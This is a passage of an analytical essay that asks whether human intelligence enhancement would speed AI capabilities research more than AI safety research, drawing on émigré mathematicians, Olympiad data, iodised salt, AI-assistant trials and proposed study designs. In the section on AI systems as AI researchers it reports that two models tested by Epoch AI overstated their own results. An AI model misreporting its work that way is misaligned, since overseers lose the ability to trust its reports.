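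Borjas and Doran think this happened because the number of research jobs hardly changed. Doctorate-granting mathematics departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. Harvard's president and the chairman of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians move into American mathematics, and all refused.

Some Americans did gain. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he asked a Soviet visitor about it and learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Students with émigré supervisors also published more than others at the same universities. But only about 3 per cent of students had an émigré supervisor, and losses among students whose American supervisors worked on similar subjects outweighed these gains.

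The evidence for complete displacement is weaker than the table suggests. The Americans with the least overlap beat their prediction by 39 per cent, so the predictions were rough. A second set of predictions, for 1992 to 2008, puts total output 284 papers a year above what it would have been without the émigrés. That difference isn't significantly different from either zero or the émigrés' full contribution of 432 papers, so we can't tell whether, over the longer period, the émigrés displaced others' work entirely or not at all.

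The number of papers is also an imperfect measure of progress, because journals have limited space. If a better theorem replaces a worse one, the number stays the same. Borjas and Doran find a small, statistically insignificant rise in total citations, and point out that the theorems nobody proved might have led to something important later.

The evidence suggests that chemistry grew more than mathematics when new talent arrived, probably because chemistry could take on new inventors and mathematics had few new jobs to offer. If the need for hard thinking determined which fields gained most from talent, mathematics should have grown more. It needs little equipment, while chemistry needs laboratories, so it ought to be a clear example of what Altman calls a cognitively constrained field. The two studies measure different things, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a field's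 gain from enhancement depends partly on whether somebody will pay for the extra work.

### Olympiad scores and later research

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which teenagers attempt six hard problems for a maximum of 42 points. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) traced all 4,710 people who last took part between 1981 and 2000. Among people from the same country and year, each extra point was associated with 2.6 per cent more mathematics publications and 4.3 per cent more citations. One standard deviation is 11 points, which corresponds to roughly 30 per cent more publications. Points on the harder problems predicted later success better than points on the easier ones.

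This is an unreliable estimate of b, the gain in output that extra ability gives a researcher, because the study includes people who left mathematics, most of whom published nothing in it. Scoring 11 points higher also went with a rise of 11 percentage points in the share who took a doctorate in mathematics, compared with an average of 22 per cent. Some of the difference in publications must therefore come from abler people being more likely to choose mathematics, rather than being better at it. Scores also reflect practice, so raising someone's intelligence might have a different effect.

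Ability seems to matter most for exceptional work. Gold medallists with a doctorate in mathematics were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the subject's highest honours, as people with doctorates from the ten best departments. Only about nine of all the participants have won one, but the result still supports Benson-Tilsen's view that a few extraordinary people can matter more than many able ones, at least in a subject like mathematics. People disagree about whether alignment is such a subject.

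Participants from low-income countries published 34 per cent less and received 56 per cent fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. Intelligent people also need universities, money and colleagues to produce research.

Agarwal and Gaule accept that bringing more gifted people into mathematics could push others out, as the Soviet émigrés did. They think the subject would still advance faster, because the most talented are unusually good at groundbreaking work. Their data can't test this, since it covers individuals rather than the total output of mathematics.

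### Iodised salt and a whole population

Salt iodisation is the nearest thing to raising intelligence across a whole population, though it isn't enhancement. Switzerland introduced iodised salt in the 1920s and 1930s. Politi (2010), in *The effects of the generalized use of iodized salt on occupational patterns*, used large differences in earlier iodine deficiency between areas to look for effects on people's careers. People born in the worst-affected areas after the change were more likely to enter cognitively demanding occupations, and they earned higher wages.

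*The Cognitive Effects of Micronutrient Deficiency* (2017), by James Feyrer, Dimitra Politi and David Weil, estimates that iodised salt raised IQ by about 15 points in the most deficient quarter of the US population. That gain is half of what strong amplification would require. It reached tens of millions of people, and nobody had planned for its effects on science.

Higher wages suggest that these people produced more. But a comparison between areas can't show whether they also took good jobs that people from other areas would have had. The work on careers shows an uneven gain across occupations, with more of the people who benefited going into cognitively demanding ones, but it doesn't compare one science with another.

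Iodine also does less for the people who matter most to AI. In one developed country, iodised salt raised school grades twice as much in the bottom quarter of pupils as in the top quarter.

### What AI assistants do to skilled work

AI assistants have reached far more researchers than any drug, and randomised trials have measured some of their effects. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues, combined three trials in which companies gave randomly chosen programmers a tool that suggests code. Among 4,867 programmers, those with the tool completed about 26 per cent more tasks, and less experienced programmers gained the most.

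METR got the opposite result with experts in its 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large public software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks from those projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 per cent.

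The tools have improved a great deal since then. In February 2026 METR reported early results from a larger trial. Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial now needed 18 per cent less time with AI than without it, and newly recruited programmers needed 4 per cent less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. They were probably also too low, because many participants had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and AI may well have helped most with those tasks.

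An enhancer could become hard to study for the same reason. Once people are sure it works, few will agree to go without it, and those who do may be the ones who benefit least.

### Which sciences use AI and publish more

Scientists in different fields took up language models at different rates. *Quantifying Large Language Model Usage in Scientific Papers* (2025), by Weixin Liang and colleagues, used changes in word frequencies to detect AI-written text in over a million papers. By September 2024, AI had modified up to 22 per cent of the text examined in computer science, but less than 10 per cent in mathematics. This fits Altman's guess that some fields would adopt enhancers early. Computer science includes most AI research, but the study measured only writing and didn't separate capabilities papers from safety papers.

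The fields that used AI most didn't gain the most in output. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) compared scientists who began using language models with similar ones who didn't. Users published 36 per cent more papers on a preprint site for physics, mathematics and computer science, 53 per cent more on a biology site and 60 per cent more on a social science site. The gains were largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, which suggests that much of the benefit was help with writing English.

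Researchers can write more papers without discovering more. Kusumegi and colleagues found that elaborate prose used to be a sign of a good paper, but that in papers written with AI it was associated with lower quality. Researchers may also have started using AI because they had a lot to write up.

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026), by Qianyue Hao and colleagues, covers 41 million papers in the natural sciences and includes older kinds of AI, such as programs that classify images. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics under study shrank by nearly 5 per cent. Ambitious scientists may be keener to use AI, so the threefold difference surely overstates AI's effect. The narrowing is more worrying in a field where researchers don't yet know which questions to ask, as Benson-Tilsen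 says is the case in alignment.

### AI systems as AI researchers

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. They said they used its model Claude in about 60 per cent of their work and were 50 per cent more productive as a result. They wouldn't otherwise have done about 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude, such as minor improvements, so the extra output was probably worth less than the average. METR's first trial is a good reason to distrust such self-assessments. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026 is better evidence, though extra computing power may explain part of that acceleration.

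Epoch AI tested something closer to original research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method to match a recent human one they hadn't seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already seen the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

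This comparison was demanding because Epoch AI chose a method that had worked, and human researchers probably discarded many others before finding it. A typical human researcher with the same budget might also have fallen well short. But the result is consistent with a company doubling its pace, if AI is much better at running experiments than at thinking of the right ones.

No published trial seems to have given the same assistant to capabilities and safety researchers and compared their gains. The speed-up formula shows how large a difference in gains would matter. Suppose everyone in both fields uses an assistant that raises capabilities researchers' output by 50 per cent, and computing power stays the same. If thinking has a weight of 0.5 in capabilities research, that research speeds up by 22 per cent. Safety research matches this if its researchers' output rises by 25 per cent, assuming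 thinking has a weight of 0.9 there, or by 40 per cent if the weight is 0.6.

Safety researchers could plausibly fall short of either figure, because they get poorer feedback. If a model overstates its results on a question with no agreed measure of success, a person has to find the mistake by reading carefully. Safety researchers outside the leading companies may also have weaker assistants. But much experimental safety research consists of coding and running tests, which AI does well.

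### Will AI speed up some fields far more than others?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the general case for uneven acceleration in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while that of AI systems could grow at least 25-fold. This is because the cost of running a given model falls about tenfold each year, and the computing power available to run it grows about 2.5-fold. Total research effort would therefore grow extremely fast once AI does as much research as people do.

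They expect the largest gains in fields that can advance by pure reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics, computer science and computational biology. They expect smaller gains in particle physics and drug development because these depend on slow or expensive experiments. They argue for this without measuring it, but OpenAI's models have since produced results in mathematics that fit their argument.

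The publication data don't fit the prediction, because mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists gained less than biologists and social scientists. But those data mostly end in 2024 and reflect help with writing, so we can learn little from them about systems that can do research themselves.

AI research is harder to place. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts computer science next to mathematics, but the largest training runs take months and cost a great deal, so research that depends on them is more like particle physics. Theoretical alignment work needs almost no experiments, so by MacAskill and Moorhouse's criterion it should speed up more than large-scale training research.

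Their criterion leaves out how easily people can check an answer. AI has done well in mathematics partly because a computer can often verify a proof. Moral philosophy, like mathematics, advances by pure reasoning, but a computer can't check whether an ethical argument is right. If alignment theory is more like philosophy in this respect, AI could generate many proposals without bringing a solution much closer.

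### What carries over to biological enhancement

The mathematicians' experience applies most directly to embryo selection, which would add able newcomers to a field. In the earlier example, there are 6,000 capabilities researchers and 600 safety researchers, and 600 newcomers choose capabilities while 60 choose safety. Suppose each newcomer is 1.5 times as productive as a present researcher. If both fields create jobs for all the newcomers, capabilities research speeds up by 7.2 per cent and safety research by 13.4 per cent. If safety has no new jobs and the 60 newcomers replace 60 existing researchers, safety research speeds up by only 4.5 per cent. Which field gains more would then depend on funding for safety jobs, however useful intelligence is to each field.

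Enhancing people who already have jobs avoids that problem, but it could still displace some other researchers. Borjas and Doran found that competition for journal space and recognition mattered, as well as competition for posts. A safety researcher who works faster may win a grant that would have gone to someone else. This displacement matters less where the extra work solves a problem that others then don't have to solve.

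Unlike enhanced people, the émigrés brought knowledge from abroad as well as ability. Diaconis needed someone who had learned different mathematics, not someone cleverer than his American colleagues. Children from embryo selection would attend the same schools and read the same papers as everyone else, so they might bring fewer fresh ideas than equally able immigrants. The long delay before the chemists had their full effect would probably apply to enhanced people too, since they would also need time to train students and attract newcomers. That delay would come on top of the 20 to 25 years they would take to grow up.

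The most useful lesson from the AI trials is that self-reports can be wrong. Skilled programmers misjudged a tool's effect on their own work by about 40 percentage points and got the direction wrong. People who take stimulants could make the same mistake, especially since the drugs made people in the knapsack trial work harder without finding better solutions.

Human enhancement would not spread as fast as AI assistants do. A company can give a better model to its whole staff in a day, and AI developers get it first because they make it. They have no similar link to the makers of enhancement drugs or the clinics that screen embryos. Assistants also run on chips that researchers could otherwise use for experiments, which enhanced brains don't need. Assistants are strong at some tasks and weak at others in ways that a rise in general intelligence probably wouldn't reproduce, so a field that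 gains a lot from AI might gain little from researchers with higher IQs.

AI assistants may also change how much enhancement is worth. If a project takes eight months of engineering and two months of deciding what to try, an enhancer that shortens the deciding by a fifth saves 12 days out of ten months, a speed-up of about 4 per cent. If AI then cuts the engineering to two months, the enhancer saves the same 12 days out of four months, a speed-up of about 11 per cent. Human intelligence would matter more, but only while people still made the decisions.

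## Studies that would measure the effect, and ways to steer it

The speed-up formula uses three numbers for each field: how much an enhancer raises a user's output (b), how many researchers use it (u) and how much the field's progress depends on thinking (s). Nobody has measured any of them separately for capabilities and safety research. But people who study AI assistants face many of the same problems, and researchers studying enhancement could borrow their study designs.

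### A survey of enhancer use

The cheapest study would be a survey of which drugs or supplements researchers in both fields took to work better in the past month, and how often. Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, a questionnaire about AI use, is a partial template because it records each person's team, experience and mix of research and engineering. However, respondents are first asked for their names. Few people would admit under their own name to taking a prescription drug without a prescription, so an outside organisation should run the survey anonymously.

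If an enhancer helps both kinds of work equally, then with the worked example's weights, capabilities work gains more than safety work only when uptake among capabilities researchers is over 1.8 times uptake among safety researchers. Measuring that ratio would therefore test the concern that enhancement favors capabilities. The threshold falls to 1.2 if the weight of thinking in safety is 0.6 instead of 0.9.

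The main weakness of surveying safety researchers is that there are few of them, about 600 technical ones according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about AI tools, only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied. At that rate, emailing all 600 would produce about 12 replies. METR got a much higher response rate from its own staff and their contacts, and it paid most participants, so a survey backed by employers could also do better than 2 per cent.

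Even then, a survey would need about 550 people in each field to reliably tell 4 per cent uptake from 8 per cent. The coin-flip method protects people who answer honestly, but half the answers carry no information, so it would need nearly 9,800 people in each, which makes it useless for a field of this size.

### A trial on matched research tasks

In a randomised crossover trial, each person works sometimes on the enhancer and sometimes on a placebo, in random order. METR's first trial of AI assistants is a good model. Programmers had to commit to a list of tasks before the researchers randomly chose which ones allowed AI, so nobody could pick tasks to suit the tool (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

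A trial of an enhancer could use matched sets of capabilities and safety tasks. In a capabilities task, participants might look for a change that lets a small model reach a given score with less computing power. In a safety task, they might look for an objective that the organisers had hidden in a model. If every participant did both kinds, the organisers could compare the two gains within the same person and recruit from outside the small safety field. A stimulant's effects last for hours, so the organisers would have to randomise by day rather than by task. Creatine takes weeks to build up, so each treatment period would have to be much longer.

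If the enhancer raised output on capabilities tasks by 10 per cent, a gain on safety tasks below the earlier threshold of 5.4 per cent would support the concern, and a larger gain would count against it.

In METR's second trial, participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one person finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden (METR 2026). METR has considered assigning each person to use AI for everything or nothing, but expects that more people would then refuse to take part. A placebo avoids most of these problems, because participants don't know whether they received the real treatment. They may still notice the effects of a stimulant, so the organisers could give the control group caffeine instead of an inactive pill, but the trial would then measure the stimulant's advantage over caffeine.

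The more serious weakness is that a task with a known answer doesn't test how well people choose what to work on. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) tested AI agents on unpublished research questions and had the original researchers judge the results. People could attempt similar questions with and without an enhancer, but each question might take weeks, so the trial would produce few results.

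### How many people the trial would need

Researchers usually want a trial to have 80 per cent power, meaning that it would detect a real effect of the expected size four times in five. They also usually accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. If half the participants take the enhancer and half take a placebo, the total number of people needed is about

31.4 / d²

where d is the effect size. An effect of 0.2 therefore takes about 785 people.

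Detecting a difference in the effect between two fields takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. Each field's estimate uses only half the participants, which doubles its variance (the square of the standard error), and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again. The trial would need about 3,140 people to detect a difference of 0.2, and 12,560 to detect a difference of 0.1. Half of them would have to be safety researchers. Even if all 600 safety researchers took part, along with 6,000 capabilities researchers, the trial could reliably detect only a difference of 0.24 or more.

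A crossover trial needs fewer people because it compares each person with themselves, so lasting differences in ability cancel out. Repeating the tasks also reduces the number of people needed, because good and bad days average out. The table assumes that lasting differences between people account for half the variance in scores, and that each person works in one field.

| Design | People needed for a difference of 0.2 | People needed for a difference of 0.1 |
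|---|---|---|
| Each person gets the enhancer or the placebo | 3,140 | 12,560 |
| Crossover, one task on each | 785 | 3,140 |
| Crossover, ten tasks on each | 79 | 314 |
| Crossover, ten tasks on each, and people respond differently | 110 | 440 |

The last row covers the case where the enhancer's true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 0.2. More tasks can't remove that variation, so even with unlimited tasks, detecting a difference of 0.1 would take about 126 people.

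A trial of 440 people is at least conceivable, though it would need 220 safety researchers, more than a third of the field. The tasks would also have to be fairly uniform, because results from real work are very noisy. METR's study of 246 tasks found that AI made programmers slower, but the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2 to 39 per cent. If research tasks vary as much, distinguishing a 10 per cent gain in capabilities from a 5.4 per cent gain in safety would take about 13,000 tasks in each field. With 220 people in each, every person would do about 60 tasks, which would take three weeks at METR's average of two hours per task. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, their pay would total about $8 million.

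For a drug that raised output by only 3 per cent, the trial would need more than ten times as many tasks. It probably wouldn't be worth running, since such a weak drug would hardly change when AGI or the safety methods arrived. A large trial would be much easier to justify if someone developed a stronger enhancer that adults could take.

### Forecasts of what extra ability would add

Nobody can run a trial of strong intelligence amplification yet, but interviewers can ask researchers what they expect it to do. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes interviews from March 2024 in which five AI researchers were asked to imagine 30 AI copies of each person at their company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, while computing power grew at its usual rate. To study enhancement, interviewers would instead ask researchers in AI development and AI safety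 to imagine the same number of people, each better at hard problems, and to estimate how much sooner they would finish a project they know well.

People may find it easier to imagine losing ability than gaining it. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland compare an ordinary AI company with one that has the same total computing power but a fifth of the staff, a fiftieth of the time and nobody above the ordinary company's median ability. Greenblatt guesses that the ordinary company would need at most a tenth of its own time to match the other's progress. He thinks this suggests that a similar change in the opposite direction, to a vast staff of world-class researchers with 50 times as long to work, would speed up progress at least tenfold.

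A study of enhancement should change only researchers' ability, because changing other factors at the same time would hide which one matters. It could survey safety and capabilities researchers on how long their own field would take to make a year's progress if it lost everyone of above-median ability. If safety researchers expected a longer delay than capabilities researchers did, this would be evidence against the concern that enhancement would speed up AI development more than safety.

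But losses and gains may not be symmetrical. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat farm, which would suffer badly with a hundredth of its water but gain little from a hundred times as much. They doubt that this asymmetry matters much for AI, because companies have increased computing power more than ten-million-fold without finding that progress depended on one narrow mix of researchers and machines. Their argument is reasonable for ability in general, but it is weak evidence about whether safety research has the same asymmetry.

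Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. In METR's survey, the typical respondent said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. METR suspects that people use AI for tasks that have become quick but aren't very important, such as building an interactive dashboard. One of its questions doesn't mention speed and instead asks how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. A survey on enhancement could ask the same about unenhanced copies. METR also recommends asking managers, who may judge their staff's output better than the staff do.

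The main weakness of forecasts is that experts can be badly wrong. Before METR's first trial, economists predicted that AI would shorten tasks by 39 per cent and machine learning experts predicted 38 per cent, but tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. Forecasters should therefore also predict something that people can check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters gave an 18 per cent chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two, if it came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects. Forecasters could similarly predict the results of a crossover trial of a weak enhancer, and those who did well would deserve more trust in their forecasts about a strong one.

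### Company records

AI companies already hold data that could help estimate s. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures of how far AI is automating its own development. One is the share of research spending that goes to computing power. If companies reported this share separately for safety and capabilities teams, researchers could use Douglas and Verstyuk's method to roughly estimate the weight of thinking in each field from the share left for pay. Other things being equal, a higher weight in capabilities would support the concern.

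This could overstate how much enhancement would help safety, because a company may give its safety team few chips. Pay would then take up most of the team's budget even if the team most needed more computing power. The organisers would have to ask safety teams what they would do with more chips, as well as how much they spend.

Companies could also compare how much AI assistants help safety projects and AI development projects. Chan and colleagues recommend this because safety may be harder to accelerate, partly since its progress is harder to measure. They consider staff surveys and standard tests of AI systems the easiest ways to compare the fields, while trials would be more informative but take much more work. If the same assistant helped safety teams much less, that would be weak evidence that enhancing human intelligence would also speed up AI development more than safety.

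Some of the records exist. Anthropic (2025) analysed 200,000 transcripts of its staff working with its coding assistant. The team that trains new models used it mainly to build new features (55 per cent of its use), often to run extra experiments. The security team used it mainly to understand code. The sample shows how each team divided its use, but not how much more work it finished. METR has tested whether 5,305 transcripts from its own staff could reveal gains in productivity, and a company could apply that approach to its safety and capabilities teams. A more basic weakness is that AI helps most with work that is easy to check, while greater human intelligence may help most with other work.

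For embryo selection, the crucial unknown is which careers the children would choose. Researchers could trace recent participants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Agarwal and Gaule did for earlier ones, and check whether higher scorers who went into AI were more likely to choose safety. If they were, that would count against the concern that enhancement would speed up AI development more than safety. The numbers would be small, though, since 500 people in AI would include only about 26 safety researchers if one in 19 chose safety.

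### Restricting enhancement to safety researchers

If these studies supported the concern, people might try to steer the effect towards safety. Markets probably wouldn't do this on their own. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when a danger is obvious and falls on the customer. After three of the first commercial jet airliners crashed within a year, rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer ones. Markets do badly when the harm is delayed, hard to measure or spread over many people. Someone who buys an enhancer may notice its side effects, but not its effect on whether safety methods arrive before AGI.

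The most direct way to favour safety would be to give an enhancer only to safety researchers. Muehlhauser considered keeping one secret among them and perhaps their supporters, but thought this looked "awfully hard". He could imagine an enhancer favouring safety if it carried, say, a 10 per cent risk of cancer, because some people devoted to safe AI might accept that risk while most AI researchers refused. If all 600 technical safety researchers used such an enhancer, about 60 would get cancer. No responsible doctor would offer it, and highly paid or ambitious capabilities researchers might accept the risk too.

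Secrecy would also need to have a large effect to be worthwhile. In the earlier race, AGI is 8 years away and safety methods are 10 years away. Making every safety researcher and nobody else 10 per cent more productive would bring the methods forward by about ten months, which is still 14 months after AGI.

*HIA and X-risk part 2* rejects restricting access to enhancement on moral and practical grounds. Benson-Tilsen thinks the inventor of an enhancer has a strong moral reason to share it immediately, though not an obligation to do so in every case. Withholding it would also cause conflict, and other people would be right to object. The case for general access is strongest for reprogenetics, because parents already use embryo screening to reduce their children's risk of disease. Embryo selection also can't be reserved for safety researchers, because it happens before anyone knows what career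 the child will choose.

A small group of enhanced people could be dangerous even if its members meant well. Benson-Tilsen worries that an early group might become close-knit, make the same mistakes about AI and fail to correct one another. Outsiders might trust the group too much, and the group might persuade society to let it build AGI. This objection applies to a secret programme for safety researchers as much as to one run by an AI company.

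### More jobs in safety research

Funding more safety researchers would probably achieve far more than today's drugs. If all 600 safety researchers took a stimulant that raised their output by 3 per cent, the field would gain the equivalent of 18 average researchers. If only 4 per cent took it, which is more realistic, the gain would be less than one researcher.

More safety jobs would also help later, because able people born through embryo selection would be less likely to merely displace others, as the Soviet mathematicians did. Unlike an enhancer, a safety job doesn't also directly speed up capabilities research, though some safety techniques improve AI products.

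Training is already expanding faster than employment. AI safety research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete their programmes in 2026, while organisations with public hiring boards had only 69 open roles in June. But money may not be the only shortage. Many fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants and still leave places empty, which suggests that they lack either applicants they consider good enough or people to supervise them. Funders of new posts would therefore have to pay for experienced supervisors too. If alignment is as hard to divide among many people as Benson-Tilsen thinks, extra posts would help experimental safety work more than theory.

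### Raising judgement as well as IQ

Enhancement would be safer if it improved people's judgement about which work to do. A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests society needs a "wisdom" test to match the IQ test, and thinks wisdom is easier to teach than other forms of intelligence but harder to raise with drugs or genetics. Benson-Tilsen points out that traits that are hard to measure are hard to increase, so the lack of a test is a serious problem.

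Forecasting may be the best available substitute, since anyone can check whether a prediction came true. A study could train people to forecast better and test whether they also chose better research projects. Tomasik reports Carl Shulman's suggestion that forecasting tournaments and prediction markets could improve how institutions respond to AI. But Tomasik adds that they would also speed up technology and, if only one government used them, might accelerate an arms race. Better forecasting could help a government win such a race without helping it judge whether to take part.

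Tomasik prefers to encourage reflection more broadly, for instance by teaching philosophy and social science alongside technical subjects, though he admits that direct work on AI risk probably does more good per dollar. Such teaching would reach today's researchers sooner than any genetic method, but nobody has shown that it changes how they choose between capabilities and safety.

Some people might want to select embryos for kindness or caution as well as intelligence. Benson-Tilsen thinks it might be good for people to have tools to influence such traits in themselves, but warns of coercion. A government that could choose its citizens' temperament might prefer obedience to good judgement.

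### Delaying enhancement

If enhancement favoured capabilities research, governments could try to delay it. Nielsen observes that a monopoly sometimes makes this possible. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. No company has a similar monopoly on enhancement drugs, because many can make modafinil. Embryo selection relies on scores developed from large genetic databases. The managers of these databases could refuse to let companies use them to develop new scores, but the existing scores would remain available.

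A delay could also backfire if only some people observed it. Tomasik warns that if society slowed down to reflect while the people pursuing fast breakthroughs carried on, caution would be less likely to prevail. Similarly, a campaign against enhancers might persuade conscientious safety researchers to give them up without changing their use at AI companies. If uptake fell from 20 to 10 per cent in safety but stayed at 40 per cent in capabilities, the campaign would make the problem worse.

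Delaying enhancement would do the most harm during a halt to AI development, because a halt meant to give enhanced people time to solve alignment would have to be extended by the same delay. The case for delay is therefore strong only if AI development has not been halted and there is good evidence that enhancement would help capabilities research more than safety research. There is no halt at present, but there is no such evidence either. With embryo selection, there is also still time to change the jobs and rules the children would encounter as adults.

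### Directing AI labour to protective work

AI companies could do more for safety by changing what their AI systems work on. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, but it disbanded the team responsible within a year. A promise like this needs someone outside the company to check it, because competition gives each company a reason to use its AI labour to improve its products instead.

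*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives an illustration of what such a shift might achieve. Its scenario multiplies the pace of safety learning by

0.5 + 0.5 × √m

where m is how many times larger safety's share of computing power becomes. If the share rises twentyfold, from 5 per cent to everything the company has, learning becomes only 2.7 times as fast. But doubling the share to 10 per cent already makes learning 21 per cent faster. These are assumptions and not measurements. If they are roughly right, a company could achieve more by giving up a small part of its computing power than by making every safety researcher 10 per cent more productive.

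AI labour would help some kinds of safety work more than others. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* found preliminary evidence that agents can't yet do such research on their own. They are better suited to running tests and looking for faults than to deciding what a solution to alignment would look like. Chan and colleagues also point out that researchers who save time with AI might spend it on capabilities instead of oversight, so companies would need to record how the saved time was used.

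It isn't always clear which work is protective. Nielsen gives the example of Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, which looked purely defensive. Many analysts thought it would make the United States less afraid of retaliation and so more likely to strike first. He also thinks some alignment research has plausibly sped up the development of superintelligence. So work that a company labels safety research could still bring AGI closer.

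Nielsen doesn't have a full solution, but he recommends that people from different backgrounds independently re-evaluate such judgements at regular intervals, and wonders whether prediction markets could help. Reviewers could repeat the comparison between capabilities and safety whenever a stronger enhancement method appeared or companies released new data on their teams. They should be free to change their minds about which field enhancement favours, because a drug that mainly helps capabilities researchers today might help safety more once AI has taken over most of the coding.
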